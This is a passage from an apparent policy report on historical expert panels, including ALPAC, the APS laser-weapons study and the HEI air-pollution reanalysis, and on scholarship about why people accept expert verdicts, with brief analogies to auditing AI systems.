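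The Academy's "final word" also came late. The Jeffries committee reported two months after the Post Office had dropped its order and Weeks had confirmed Astin as director. Martin concludes that the scientists won a political fight over who controls scientific institutions, but not by convincing the government about the battery. In its final report, the Small Business Committee still called the question unresolved.

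### ALPAC and machine translation

In the 1950s American military and intelligence agencies began paying for computer programs that would translate Russian scientific papers into English. By 1963 experts disagreed strongly about whether the work had a future. The director of the National Science Foundation, acting also for the Department of Defense and the Central Intelligence Agency, asked the National Academy of Sciences for a committee to advise the three agencies, which paid for it. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) first met in April 1964, and the Academy published its findings as *Language and Machines* in November 1966.

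John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the committee. By the end it had five other members: the psychologist John Carroll, the linguist Eric Hamp, the computer scientist Alan Perlis, and David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, who had both worked on machine translation. Hutchins, a historian of the field, wrote in *ALPAC* (1996), on the report's thirtieth anniversary, that Hays and Oettinger had become disillusioned with its progress. Supporters of the research had reason to respect their knowledge but also to distrust them, because they had given up on the subject. Active researchers gave evidence, but none sat on the committee.

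The committee first decided what would count as success. The government could justify the spending either as basic research or as a way to get cheaper and better translations soon, and members judged that most existing projects had the second aim. They therefore compared the machines with the human translators agencies could hire.

To test quality, Carroll had readers rate human and machine translations of Russian scientific text for clarity and faithfulness to the original. Readers could work out most of the unedited machine output, but it was sometimes misleading or wrong, and it took about twice as long to read as a good human translation.

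Agencies were paying human translators between $9 and $66 per 1,000 words. When the committee added the value of readers' time to the price of each method, human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. Having people correct the machine's output was also slow. Documents that went through the Air Force's machine system took 109 days, mostly because of correction and production, while outside contractors took at least 65.

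The committee also found no shortage of translators. About 500 people had registered for translation work in the Washington area, and no government translating post was vacant. The largest government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The committee concluded that useful machine translation did not exist and that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect" of it. It recommended research on better aids for human translators and on ways of measuring translation quality.

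Hutchins accepts that the quality was poor and that the results did not seem to justify the money, but he complains that the committee stretched its evidence too far. It considered only the translation of Russian for American officials and scientists, and ignored business, other countries and every other language. It defined machine translation as a process without human editing, so it counted any system that needed an editor as a failure, however useful the result. It printed sample output from four systems beside sentences from a public demonstration in 1954 and remarked that the 1954 sentences read better. But engineers had built the 1954 system to handle those few sentences, whereas two of the four newer systems were still prototypes, and all four translated general text without any preparation of their dictionaries.

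The committee was also selective about its own findings. In one trial, eight translators found correcting machine output harder than translating from scratch, six found it about the same and eight found it easier. The main report included a long quotation from a translator who disliked correcting machine output. The committee's most quoted figure, some $20 million in government spending on machine translation and related subjects, included computer equipment, conferences and the committee's own $59,000. Hutchins estimates that perhaps $12–13 million went to American research on machine translation.

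The agencies accepted the verdict. Hutchins writes that substantial American funding stopped for some twenty years and that interest in the subject became almost shameful. He also warns against exaggerating the report's effect, since several projects, including Harvard's, had ended before it appeared, and a few continued into the 1970s. Nelson (1967), in a news report for *Science*, named only Texas, Georgetown and the CIA among the few institutions still working on the subject.

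Harvey Brooks, who chaired the Academy's Committee on Science and Public Policy, foresaw that readers would take the report too far. In July 1966, before publication, he wrote that it might lead agencies to stop funding computational linguistics altogether. At his committee's request, Pierce added a plea for $2.5–3 million a year for basic research on language with computers. The plea appeared in the published volume as a covering letter, but it did little to soften the message most people took from the rest.

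Later history supports the committee's account of the systems it saw, but not the lesson many people drew from it. The Air Force kept using its machine translations, and in 1970 it replaced the old system with SYSTRAN, a descendant of one of the four programs whose output the committee had presented as discouraging. Machine translation is now an everyday tool, although it relies on methods, data and computers that nobody had in 1966. The committee's evidence about the present was strong, but it published its conclusion about the future with the same confidence on much weaker evidence.

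A 1973 British report on AI had similar effects, though one person wrote it. The Science Research Council, which funded British university research, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to survey the field. Lighthill did not work in AI and relied mainly on reading and conversations. He judged that AI had fallen far short of its promises, partly because methods that worked on toy problems broke down when the number of possibilities grew, and he was especially sceptical of general-purpose robots. The Council published his paper with replies from AI researchers, and the BBC broadcast a debate between him and some of them. British funding for AI then shrank to a few universities. ALPAC could defend its conclusions with an experiment, cost figures and the agreement of six people from different fields, while Lighthill had only his judgement and reputation. His critics could therefore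 dismiss the report as one outsider's opinion, but the Council had asked for his advice and largely acted on it.

### The physicists' study of laser weapons

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to develop a defence that could destroy nuclear missiles in flight. The Pentagon set up the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) to pursue it. The proposed weapons included lasers and beams of subatomic particles, together called directed-energy weapons, and physicists disagreed widely about whether these could work.

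The council of the American Physical Society, the main association of American physicists, authorised the best-known assessment itself that November, without a commission from any outside body. But the Society needed the Pentagon's help because much of the relevant research was secret. According to Physics Today, Richard DeLauer, then the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, wrote in December 1983 to endorse an independent study by "a prestigious professional organization" such as the Society.

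Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories led the study group. Bloembergen had won a Nobel Prize for his work with lasers, and Patel had invented the carbon dioxide laser. The other members came from universities, industry and government laboratories, including some that worked on the weapons. They received classified briefings but had to produce a public report, and officials had to clear the text for release. The council had hoped to publish in the autumn of 1985, but the report came out on 23 April 1987.

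The group compared what each device had achieved with what it would need to destroy a missile at long range. In the summary that The Scientist's *APS* reprinted, it estimated that every existing candidate needed to improve by "two or more orders of magnitude" (at least a hundredfold) in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defence. The American Physical Society's *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology* describes the gap for each device. Chemical lasers had passed 200 kilowatts and needed at least a hundred times more. Excimer lasers, which fire short pulses of ultraviolet light, needed about ten thousand times more energy per pulse. The group thought scientists had yet to confirm much of the basic physics of X-ray lasers powered by a nuclear explosion. Overall, it judged that even an informed decision about whether such weapons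 would work would require "a decade or more" of intensive research.

The size of such a gap depends on both the laser's power and the power a weapon would need. Researchers can measure the first in a laboratory. The second depends on the weapon's distance from its targets, how many missiles an enemy launches at once, how tough their casings are and what else the enemy does to protect them. Most of these factors are secret or must be guessed, so a defender of the programme could accept every laboratory measurement and still argue that the group had set the requirement too high.

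The programme's supporters replied within weeks. In May 1987 Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, published a 70-page paper by its physicist Gregory Canavan that criticised the study and was optimistic about a directed-energy defence. *Debate on APS Directed Energy Weapons Study*, by Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, then presented the two sides' arguments on ten technical issues, with the study's leaders answering point by point. The exchange was unusual for a subject with so much secret research. Readers without clearances could follow both sides' reasoning but could not check all the facts behind it.

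SDIO itself was milder. The head of its directed-energy office circulated the Society's report together with the agency's own perspectives in *Selected Material Concerning Directed Energy Weapons*, and wrote that he supported vigorous debate. Robert Park, who ran the Society's Washington office and so was hardly neutral, complained in *The APS Report Weathers Its Critics* that groups promoting the Initiative had tried to discredit the study.

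Gwynne observed at the time, in *Physicists Question SDI Weapons*, that people almost inevitably read a political meaning into every action connected with such a report. The Society's council made this easier by adopting, in the same week, a separate statement against any early commitment to deploy missile defences. The study group had not made that recommendation, but a critic could now say that the body behind the technical report had a policy to promote.

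By the time the verdict appeared, the part of the programme it covered had also become less urgent. While the group was working, SDIO shifted its near-term plans towards kinetic-energy weapons, which destroy a missile by hitting it, and kept directed energy largely for telling warheads from decoys. The physicist George Pake, who reviewed the study for the Society, acknowledged in a letter quoted in Physics Today that kinetic weapons lay outside the group's task and that it had concentrated on destroying targets. The group also did not examine how well SDIO was running its research.

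That part of the verdict has held up well. The Pentagon wound up SDIO in 1993 without having deployed a directed-energy weapon against missiles. A large chemical laser carried on a converted Boeing 747 destroyed a test missile in flight in February 2010, but the Pentagon cancelled the project soon afterwards. However, "a decade or more" had no upper limit, so almost any delay would have been consistent with it. The estimates for the separate devices could more easily have been proved wrong.

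### The reanalysis of two air-pollution studies

Two American studies in the 1990s linked long exposure to fine particles (soot and other matter less than 2.5 micrometres across) with earlier death. The Harvard Six Cities Study, published in 1993, followed about 8,000 adults for 14 to 16 years. The American Cancer Society study of 1995 covered about 550,000 people, roughly 295,000 of them in 50 urban areas with measurements of fine particles. Both compared death rates in dirtier and cleaner places after allowing for smoking and other differences between residents. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied heavily on the two studies when it set its first national limits on fine particles in 1997.

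Industries that faced large costs, and their allies in Congress, demanded the underlying data. The Harvard researchers refused to make the records public because they had promised participants confidentiality. Critics reasonably objected to basing an expensive rule on calculations that no outsider had checked, though the researchers also had reasonable grounds for saying they had no right to hand over people's medical histories. Harvard and the American Cancer Society resolved the dispute by asking the Health Effects Institute to arrange an independent reanalysis.

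The Institute, founded in 1980, studies the health effects of pollution from vehicles and other sources. It receives its core funding in roughly equal shares from the EPA and the motor industry, which usually want different answers. EPA's *Extended Follow-Up and Spatial Analysis of the American Cancer Society Study*, a grant record for later work on the same data, notes that the agency awards the overall grant but does not choose or set up the individual studies under it.

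An expert panel at the Health Effects Institute chose a team led by the Canadian statistician Daniel Krewski, and a separate group reviewed its results. The team got the confidential records on condition that it protect them. *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* describes how the team first audited a sample of the original data and tried to reproduce the published numbers. It then tested whether the findings held under other statistical models and whether other explanations could account for them.

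The audit found a few errors in coding and in which subjects the researchers had included. Correcting them left the main results nearly identical to the originals, according to the Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000). A ratio of 1.26 means the death rate was 26 percent higher in the most polluted city or area than in the least polluted one.

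| Study | Difference in fine particles (micrograms per cubic metre) | Original risk ratio | Reanalysed risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Six Cities | 18.6 | 1.26 | 1.28 |
| American Cancer Society | 24.5 | 1.17 | 1.18 |

The second stage mattered more, because someone can reproduce a calculation exactly and still repeat its mistakes. The team added other pollutants, climate, and social and economic conditions to the analysis, and the link between particles and mortality largely held. But the team also found that the risk was smaller among better-educated people, for reasons it could not determine, and that deaths were associated with sulfur dioxide, a gas from burning coal and oil. One could therefore still argue that particles were partly a proxy for a wider mixture of pollutants. Both studies had only observed people where they lived, so no reanalysis of them could prove on its own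 that the particles caused the deaths.

After 2000 it was hard to claim that the original researchers had miscalculated or hidden bad data, so the critics turned to other arguments. *Chronic Exposure to Fine Particles and Mortality* (Lepeule 2012) summarises objections by the statistician Suresh Moolgavkar, who argued that the standard model might not control properly for other risks, that harm might not rise in a straight line with exposure, and that the studies had few observations at low pollution levels. These are serious technical points, and the last one matters most when a regulator tightens a limit that is already low.

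Other opponents kept demanding open data, though Krewski's team had already checked the records. In 2018 the EPA, under new leadership, proposed restricting its use of studies whose raw data were not public. It completed a version of the rule in January 2021, and a federal court struck it down within weeks.

Longer follow-ups of the same people have supported the original findings. Pope, Burnett and colleagues reported in 2002 that each additional 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre was associated with about 4 percent more deaths from all causes in the American Cancer Society group. Lepeule estimated 14 percent for the Six Cities group, using data up to 2009. DieselNet's *New HEI study confirms health risks from particle pollution* (2009) reported that an extended analysis of the Cancer Society data confirmed the risk and suggested that the effect on heart disease might be much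 larger than researchers had thought. The three agree on the direction of the effect but differ on its size. Because they reuse the same two groups of people, they are weaker support than three independent studies would be. Research on other populations, including Americans covered by Medicare, has also linked fine particles with earlier death.

### Which verdicts held, and who accepted them

The main technical findings of all four panels have held up. Only ALPAC's need a large qualification, because the committee judged the prospects of the whole field by the failure of the machines of its time.

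ALPAC made the weakest inferences but had the quickest effect, because the agencies that asked for its advice also controlled the funding, and the researchers it ruled against had few allies. The Jeffries committee had excellent evidence on a simple question but persuaded few of Ritchie's supporters, who included customers, distributors and senators. None of them had agreed to accept the Academy's answer. The physicists likewise had no agreement with SDIO about what would follow from their findings. A referee for AI could be right and still have little influence unless developers and governments commit in advance to act on its findings, preferably in more detail than Ritchie did with Astin.

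The air-pollution reanalysis came closest to satisfying both sides, at least on whether the original numbers were right. The Institute's joint funding may have helped, but Krewski's team also had the raw records and a narrower question than the other panels, and one case is not enough to separate these causes. Randomised trials that vary who pays the auditor can isolate the effect of funding much better.

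The access each panel needed also depended on the question. The Jeffries committee could rely on reports because Ritchie's supporters disputed the Bureau's methods more than its honesty. The air-pollution critics suspected the data themselves, so the Institute had to send someone to look at the records. Critics of AI developers often suspect the data too, and a panel that read only the developers' published reports would not address that suspicion. The Institute's arrangement shows that a trusted team can examine confidential material and publish a verdict without releasing it. Officials controlled what the physicists could print, which worked less well because it slowed the report and left both sides relying on facts that readers could not see.

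Every panel could also find qualified people with no direct stake in the result. Some came from large industrial laboratories such as Bell Laboratories, which supplied the chairman of ALPAC and one of the two leaders of the weapons study. In AI, few qualified people work outside the companies that make the claims.

Four famous cases cannot show how often expert panels are right, because a panel that gave a bad answer and was forgotten would not be among them. The Mesmer and Harrison affairs have the same limitation. All four panels were also American and drew on the same few universities, laboratories and learned societies.

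A subtler problem is that three of the four verdicts were negative. The panels said that the additive did not work, that machine translation was not useful and that the weapons were a long way off. Most heavily promoted inventions disappoint, at least for a while, so a panel that always answered "no" or "not yet" would have done almost as well on these three claims. These verdicts give no evidence that a panel can recognise a new technology that works as its makers claim, or one that is more dangerous than they admit. The air-pollution team upheld a positive claim, but it concerned a statistical link in existing data, and checking that is very different from judging a new machine. A fair estimate of how reliable such panels are would require listing every panel that judged disputed technical claims over some period, including forgotten ones, and checking how each verdict turned out.

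## Why people accept or reject an expert verdict

Whether people accept an expert verdict depends on more than whether it is right. The Bureau of Standards was right about AD-X2 but lost most of its disputes over it. ALPAC drew a conclusion about the future that its evidence could not support, and most American funding for machine translation stopped. Historians, sociologists and philosophers have offered several accounts of what else matters, many based on close study of a single dispute.

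### Witnesses to the air pump

*Seeing and Believing*, a chapter of Shapin and Schaffer's *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985), examines how the chemist Robert Boyle persuaded people in the 1660s to believe in experiments they had not seen. His main instrument was an air pump that Robert Hooke and the instrument maker Greatorex built in 1658–59. An operator worked a piston to draw air out of a glass globe. Globes cracked and seals leaked, so Boyle's results depended on people agreeing that the globe was empty enough.

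Boyle and his colleagues ran his air pump in the Royal Society's meeting rooms, and under Hooke's rules some of those present signed a register as witnesses. Boyle compared this to a murder trial, where one witness is not enough to convict but two equally credible ones usually are. Some witnesses counted for more than others, and for his most important experiment Boyle named three mathematics professors as witnesses, including Christopher Wren. He also published instructions so that others could repeat his work, but more than eight years later he admitted that few had succeeded.

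Most people therefore had only Boyle's reports to go on. He made these very long, with realistic engravings and accounts of failed experiments, so that readers could picture the scene almost as if they were there. Shapin, in *Pump and Circumstance*, calls this "virtual witnessing" and explains it as a way to enlarge the public for an experiment. Boyle also wrote confidently about what he had seen and tentatively about its causes, so people with rival theories of air could still agree that a mouse had died in the globe.

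The philosopher Thomas Hobbes was not persuaded by Robert Boyle's air-pump experiments. He argued that the pump's glass globe was always full, citing leaks, and he denied that the Royal Society's rooms were a public place. He had a point about the rooms, since the Society decided who could enter. The same objection applies to an AI evaluator that examines a company's private models and then publishes a report. Readers are at best virtual witnesses, who can picture only what the company lets the evaluator describe.

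Schuster (2020), in *Schuster and Taylor vs Shapin on the 'Origin of Modern Science'*, objects that Shapin portrays the early Royal Society as a sharp break with older natural philosophy. Even if Schuster is right, Boyle did use these techniques, though it is harder to tell how many readers they won over. Boyle also had an advantage few referees share, because as an earl's son he could be modest in print without losing standing.

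### The experimenter's regress

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, studied a dispute that careful reports and repeated experiments failed to settle. In 1969 Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, announced that he had detected gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space that follow from Einstein's general theory of relativity. He used large aluminium bars hung in a vacuum, with crystals that turned their vibrations into electrical signals, and compared bars in different places to rule out local disturbances. He counted about seven signals a day, which seemed far too many because a universe that gave off so much energy would soon burn itself up.

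Collins (2016), in *The book, the author, the community and expertise*, recalls conducting eight interviews with scientists in 1972 and 14 more in 1975–76. According to *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten's summary of Collins's main chapter on the case, six other experiments looked for the gravitational waves Weber claimed to have detected and found nothing. Weber found fault with all six, and even his critics found fault with five.

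Collins explains this with a loop he calls the experimenter's regress. To find out whether strong enough waves reach the Earth, physicists need a good detector, and they know a detector is good if it gives the correct result. But the correct result depends on whether the waves are there, which is what they built the detector to find out. In ordinary work, scientists escape the loop because they already know what result to expect. Someone who copies a proven laser, for example, can see whether it fires. Following the instructions does not prove that an experimenter is competent, because experiments depend on skills that nobody can fully write down.

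The physicists Collins interviewed had no agreed test of competence, so they judged one another partly by personality, past failures, the prestige of a university and even nationality. The dispute ended around 1975 for almost everyone except Weber and his supporters. In *Son of Seven Sexes* (1981), Collins gives much of the credit to the physicist Richard Garwin, the first to state in print without hedging that Weber was wrong. Others then made their own conclusions firmer. A member of the most combative group told Collins that an ordinary paper reporting no waves "would have just sunk without trace".

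Allan Franklin, a physicist and historian of science, replied that the critics had good scientific reasons. They had calibrated their detectors by sending known electrical pulses into the bars, and this suggested that their instruments were at least as sensitive as Weber's. *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017) summarises Franklin's view that calibration lets physicists check a result without first agreeing on how to interpret it. Collins had already argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that one could always dispute whether such a pulse mimics a gravitational wave, and that Weber could have held out longer by rejecting the comparison.

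Franklin seems more convincing than Collins on whether the physicists were reasonable. The case against Weber rested on more than calibration. One of his computer programs contained an error that produced false matches between detectors. He also once reported matches with another group's data before learning that the two recordings were four hours apart, which means his method was finding matches in noise. Feiten also points out that scientists' use of personal criteria does not show that they had no scientific ones. But Collins is right that no single result forced agreement, and that a determined opponent can always question a test.

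Collins has since put his position more cautiously. In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (Collins 2018), he writes that data cannot settle a dispute in the short run while scientists are willing to argue, and that nobody can know whether nature settles it in the long run. When much larger detectors picked up a signal in September 2015, he himself believed in it within three days.

### Tests that find nothing

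The regress is most troublesome when a test is meant to show that something is absent. When the bars used by Weber's critics detected nothing, this could mean that there were no waves or that the bars were not sensitive enough. Testers who fail to get dangerous help from an AI system face the same doubt. The most direct proof of their skill would be to find the danger, which is impossible if there is none. A working attack also proves that the tester was skilled enough, so the regress is a much bigger problem for safety claims than for capability claims.

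Calibration offers a partial solution. Managers of the later gravitational-wave detectors secretly inserted fake signals, called "blind injections", to make the scientists practise for a real one. Someone could likewise hide known flaws in an AI system and count how many the testers find, to estimate their chance of finding a real one. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a particular flaw exists, and the testers don't find it. The probability that it exists falls to about 9 percent if they would find such a flaw 90 percent of the time, but only to about 41 percent if they would find it 30 percent of the time. These figures depend on the planted flaws being as hard to find as real ones, which critics could dispute just as Collins disputes the electrical pulses.

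Mazur (1981), in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, uses an imaginary claim that five gallons of apple juice a year is harmful to illustrate the general difficulty. No number of healthy drinkers would rule out a rare or slow effect. Judges could at most say that any harm is too small for the existing studies to detect, and someone would still have to decide how small a harm is acceptable.

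### Regulators and their scientific advisers

That decision is partly about values, yet regulators often ask scientists to make it. *The Fifth Branch*, by Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, examines the scientists who advise American agencies on chemicals, drugs and pollution. It starts from some well-known failures, including one over nitrite, a preservative in bacon. In 1978, after a single rat study linked nitrite to cancer, officials announced that they might phase it out. Other pathologists re-examined the tissue and found far fewer tumours, and the government dropped the idea in 1980.

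Such failures led to calls for more independent review, but review did not always end a dispute. In 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed banning Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. Its scientific panel judged the evidence too weak, and the agency dropped the proposal. Four years later an environmental group's report and a television broadcast alarmed the public, and the manufacturer stopped selling Alar for use on food.

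Jasanoff argues that advisers cannot simply supply the science and leave the policy to others. In her own summary, *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, she writes that the boundary between science and policy "is not predetermined" and that people draw it in the course of giving advice. They also draw it to suit their own interests, as she shows in *Contested Boundaries in Policy-Relevant Science*, a paper on the regulation of carcinogens. Calling a question "risk assessment" tends to give it to scientists, while calling it "risk management" gives it to officials. On her account, advice works best when advisers and agencies negotiate this boundary. But a panel could negotiate skilfully, win acceptance and still be wrong about the chemical it assessed.

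In *Science on Stage*, Stephen Hilgartner compares expert advice to theatre. An advisory body presents a finished report in one voice and keeps its drafts and quarrels backstage, while its opponents try to expose them through leaks. He examines three National Academy of Sciences projects on diet. The Academy's 1980 report, *Toward Healthful Diets*, found no sound basis for recommending dietary changes to reduce cancer risk. Critics publicised its authors' consulting work for food companies, and the report lost much of its authority. In 1982 another Academy committee linked some foods to cancer and proposed interim guidelines. In 1985 the Academy withheld the third report, on recommended amounts of nutrients, after its authors and reviewers disagreed.

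The industry ties may not explain why the 1980 report differed from its successor. *National Academy of Sciences' Reports on Diet and Health*, by Congress's audit office, the GAO, attributes the difference to the scientists' views on how much evidence they needed before giving advice. Even the Center for Science in the Public Interest, which campaigns against conflicts of interest on Academy committees, concedes that it is "impossible to know" whether avoiding them would have improved the committees' recommendations. The 1980 report's caution also looks less foolish since 2006, when the Women's Health Initiative, a large American trial, reported that a low-fat diet had not significantly reduced breast or bowel cancer. This result does not show that the whole report was right, but people had rejected it largely because of who wrote it.

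Cash, Clark and colleagues conclude in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* that technical advice is more likely to have an effect when it is relevant, credible and legitimate. Relevance, which they call salience, means that the advice answers a question someone has to decide, and arrives in time for the decision. A forecast of a season's total rainfall, for example, may be accurate and still not help a farmer who needs to know when the rain will start. The physicists' report on laser weapons lost some relevance because the Pentagon had turned to other weapons by the time the report came out.

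Improving one of these qualities can weaken another. For instance, putting industry and campaigners on a panel may make it look fairer to both but less expert to scientists. Cash, Clark, Alcock and others discuss such trade-offs in a companion paper on water management, farm research, El Niño forecasts and fisheries. The case studies suggest that all three qualities matter, but they cannot show how much each contributes.

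### How a layperson can choose between experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how people should choose between experts who disagree, rather than how they do. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, outside assessments of their expertise (including formal qualifications), their interests and biases, and their track records.

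A layperson usually cannot judge the technical steps in an argument, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman counts this as a sign of greater expertise, though he warns that well-coached witnesses can fake it.

Numbers can mislead because experts may copy one another. Suppose an expert would endorse a claim 80 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent if it were false. A layperson who began at even odds should be 80 percent confident after hearing her endorse it. If a second, equally reliable expert agrees after an independent check, confidence should rise to about 94 percent. If the second expert merely repeats the first, it should stay at 80. Goldman states the condition for a second opinion Y to add support to an opinion X about a claim H:

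P(Y endorses H | X endorses H, and H is true) > P(Y endorses H | X endorses H, and H is false)

The 80 or more specialists who signed the open letter about Claude Fable 5 add weight only to the extent that they had their own way to tell whether Anthropic was right. Qualifications have a similar weakness, because they mostly show that other experts in the same field approve of the person who holds them.

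Experts' interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38 percent of studies sponsored by nonprofits but only 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Part of that gap could arise because companies fund studies of their more promising drugs. Knowing experts' interests also does not help much when both experts have a stake, or when a whole field exaggerates its findings to attract money.

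Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence. His example is a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Only specialists can predict it today, but anyone there on the day can check. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things, especially where countless wrong answers are possible, must know something that others do not. Proven experts can then vouch for others and train them. Unlike the other four kinds of evidence, a track record lets a layperson check an expert's predictions against what happens, instead of relying on other people's opinions or the expert's manner.

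Goldman admits track records are seldom available. Jurors, for example, cannot look up how often each expert witness has been right. Laypeople can also misread the record. Goldman suggests they can verify a repair by seeing that the treated system recovers faster than untreated ones. Most of Ritchie's customers credited his battery additive, AD-X2, without making that comparison, and they could not check the Bureau of Standards' record on battery additives for themselves. Past success is also weaker evidence when the new question is of a different kind, and a layperson may not be able to tell whether it is.

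### Who counts as an expert

Goldman's layperson already knows which experts to choose between, but sometimes people also disagree about who counts as an expert. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain left radioactive caesium on the hills of Cumbria in northern England, and the government restricted the sale of sheep. Government scientists expected the problem to pass within weeks, but on some farms the restrictions lasted for decades because the caesium stayed available to plants in the peaty soil. The sociologist Brian Wynne found that the scientists had also ignored what farmers knew about how sheep live on those hills.

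Collins and Evans, in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, use Wynne's case to separate expertise from qualifications. They distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently with the people who do it. The farmers had contributory expertise without formal qualifications. On this view, the scientists should have consulted them as fellow experts, not as members of the public whose feelings mattered. Likewise, someone who breaks AI safeguards for a living may be a better judge of them than a famous professor who has never tried. A panel's chair might need only interactional expertise, which Collins acquired over decades among physicists.

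Collins and Evans later said they wrote their paper to oppose the view, then dominant in their field, that problems with expert advice could be solved by giving experts less influence and citizens more. They would choose who takes part in a technical judgement by what they know, which sometimes means including more people and sometimes fewer. Jasanoff and Wynne both objected that someone must first decide what the question is. For example, a ministry may ask how much caesium is in the meat, while a farmer asks whether the farm will survive. Technical skill does not show which of these questions a panel should answer.

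### The science court

Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory, had hoped to keep such questions out of expert hearings. In 1967 he proposed what people later called a "science court", and a presidential task force under him worked out the details in 1976. *Science Court Experiment* describes a procedure in which advocates for each side would state the facts they relied on and cross-examine each other. Scientifically trained judges from outside the field would then rule on the facts, without recommending policy. Banks (1980), in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*, adds that the judges would come from neighbouring disciplines.

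There is a good case for a science court, in which opposing experts argue before neutral judges. Scientists who disagree in the media can exaggerate freely because nobody makes them answer an opponent's best point. If they had to write down precise claims, they might find that they agreed on many of them. Opponents also have a motive to find weaknesses that a committee seeking consensus might miss, and outsiders could see which objections went unanswered. Neutral judges would have spared John Harrison from having his watch tested by the leading advocate of a rival method. Elected politicians would still decide what to do, so experts could not present their political preferences as science. Such a court might have been a good place to settle questions like whether other AI models could find the same flaws as Fable.

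The separation of facts from values is the weakest part of the plan. The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, in Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), rejects Kantrowitz's strict division, though she wants to revive the court in another form. The diet reports show why the division is hard to maintain. To say whether a food "causes" cancer, judges must decide how strong the evidence has to be, which depends partly on whether they think a false alarm or a missed danger is worse. Judges could reduce the problem by reporting probabilities instead of verdicts, but the public would find probabilities harder to use.

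Cross-examination also rewards good debaters, and a hearing with two sides can make a fringe view look as if half the profession holds it. If Collins is right that experimental skill is partly unwritten, judges from a neighbouring field may miss faults that a practitioner would notice.

The science court was rarely tried, probably because no agency had to use it and a party that benefits from doubt has little reason to take part. In 1977 the governor of Minnesota offered one to farmers fighting a high-voltage power line. The farmers and the power companies could not agree on which questions the court would hear, and it never met.

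The closest American test concerned the sweetener aspartame. In 1980 the Food and Drug Administration convened a Public Board of Inquiry, a panel of three outside scientists, to hear the manufacturer and its critics. The board rejected a claim that aspartame would cause brain damage, but it thought the rat studies had not ruled out brain tumours and advised against approval until better studies were done. The agency's new commissioner judged the same studies sufficient and approved aspartame in 1981. It is hard to prove that a risk is absent, and because the board's advice was not binding, an official with a different standard of proof could overrule it.

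### Whether competence is enough

These scholars mostly studied fierce controversies, which attract more study than verdicts nobody disputes. Many expert verdicts are more like the Paris Academy's report on Tilhaye's pump, which caused no known quarrel. In such cases, a reputation for competence may be all a body needs.

On disputed cases, the most direct disagreement is between Kantrowitz and Jasanoff. Kantrowitz believed that competent, neutral judges could win acceptance for their findings if they stayed out of policy. Jasanoff thinks that nobody can separate the facts from policy without making a policy choice, so competence must be combined with negotiation. The diet reports support Jasanoff, because competent committees at the same Academy disagreed about how much proof they needed. The air-pollution reanalysis gives Kantrowitz some support, because a skilled team largely ended a narrow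 argument over the original numbers. Competence probably does more to win acceptance when the parties have agreed on the question, and on what would answer it, before they know the result.

Goldman and Collins differ on whether outsiders can recognise competence. Goldman's best examples are eclipses and repairs, where everyone can eventually see whether the expert was right. Collins studied gravitational-wave physicists while their dispute was still unresolved, as it was in 1972, when calling an experimenter competent already meant taking a side. An AI developer's claim that its model can do something may soon be settled because other people can try the model, but a claim that a model will never help with a serious attack may stay unresolved.

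## What experiments, voting records and surveys measure

Most of the evidence so far comes from single disputes, which cannot show how much difference any one arrangement makes. Researchers can answer parts of that question with quantitative data. Economists have run a randomised experiment on who chooses and pays an auditor, health researchers have counted how often the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) follows its outside advisers, and social scientists have asked people in 68 countries whether they trust scientists. Only the experiment checked experts' reports against an independent measurement.

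### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required highly polluting factories to get a yearly environmental audit. Auditors visited each factory for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor. The court's safeguards included a limit of three consecutive years auditing the same factory, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their licence. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factory operators considered the reports unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile factory, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

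In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system with the regulator's help. They studied all 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat that needed an audit from a private firm. A lottery put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.

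In the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers calculated

(auditor's reading − re-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of the re-check readings

and averaged the results into one score per auditor, with zero meaning perfect agreement. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000.

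Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at some plants that were under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The table compares the two systems at that point, using figures calculated from the study's regression estimates.

| | Auditors' readings within the legal limit | Re-check readings within the legal limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
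| New rules | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

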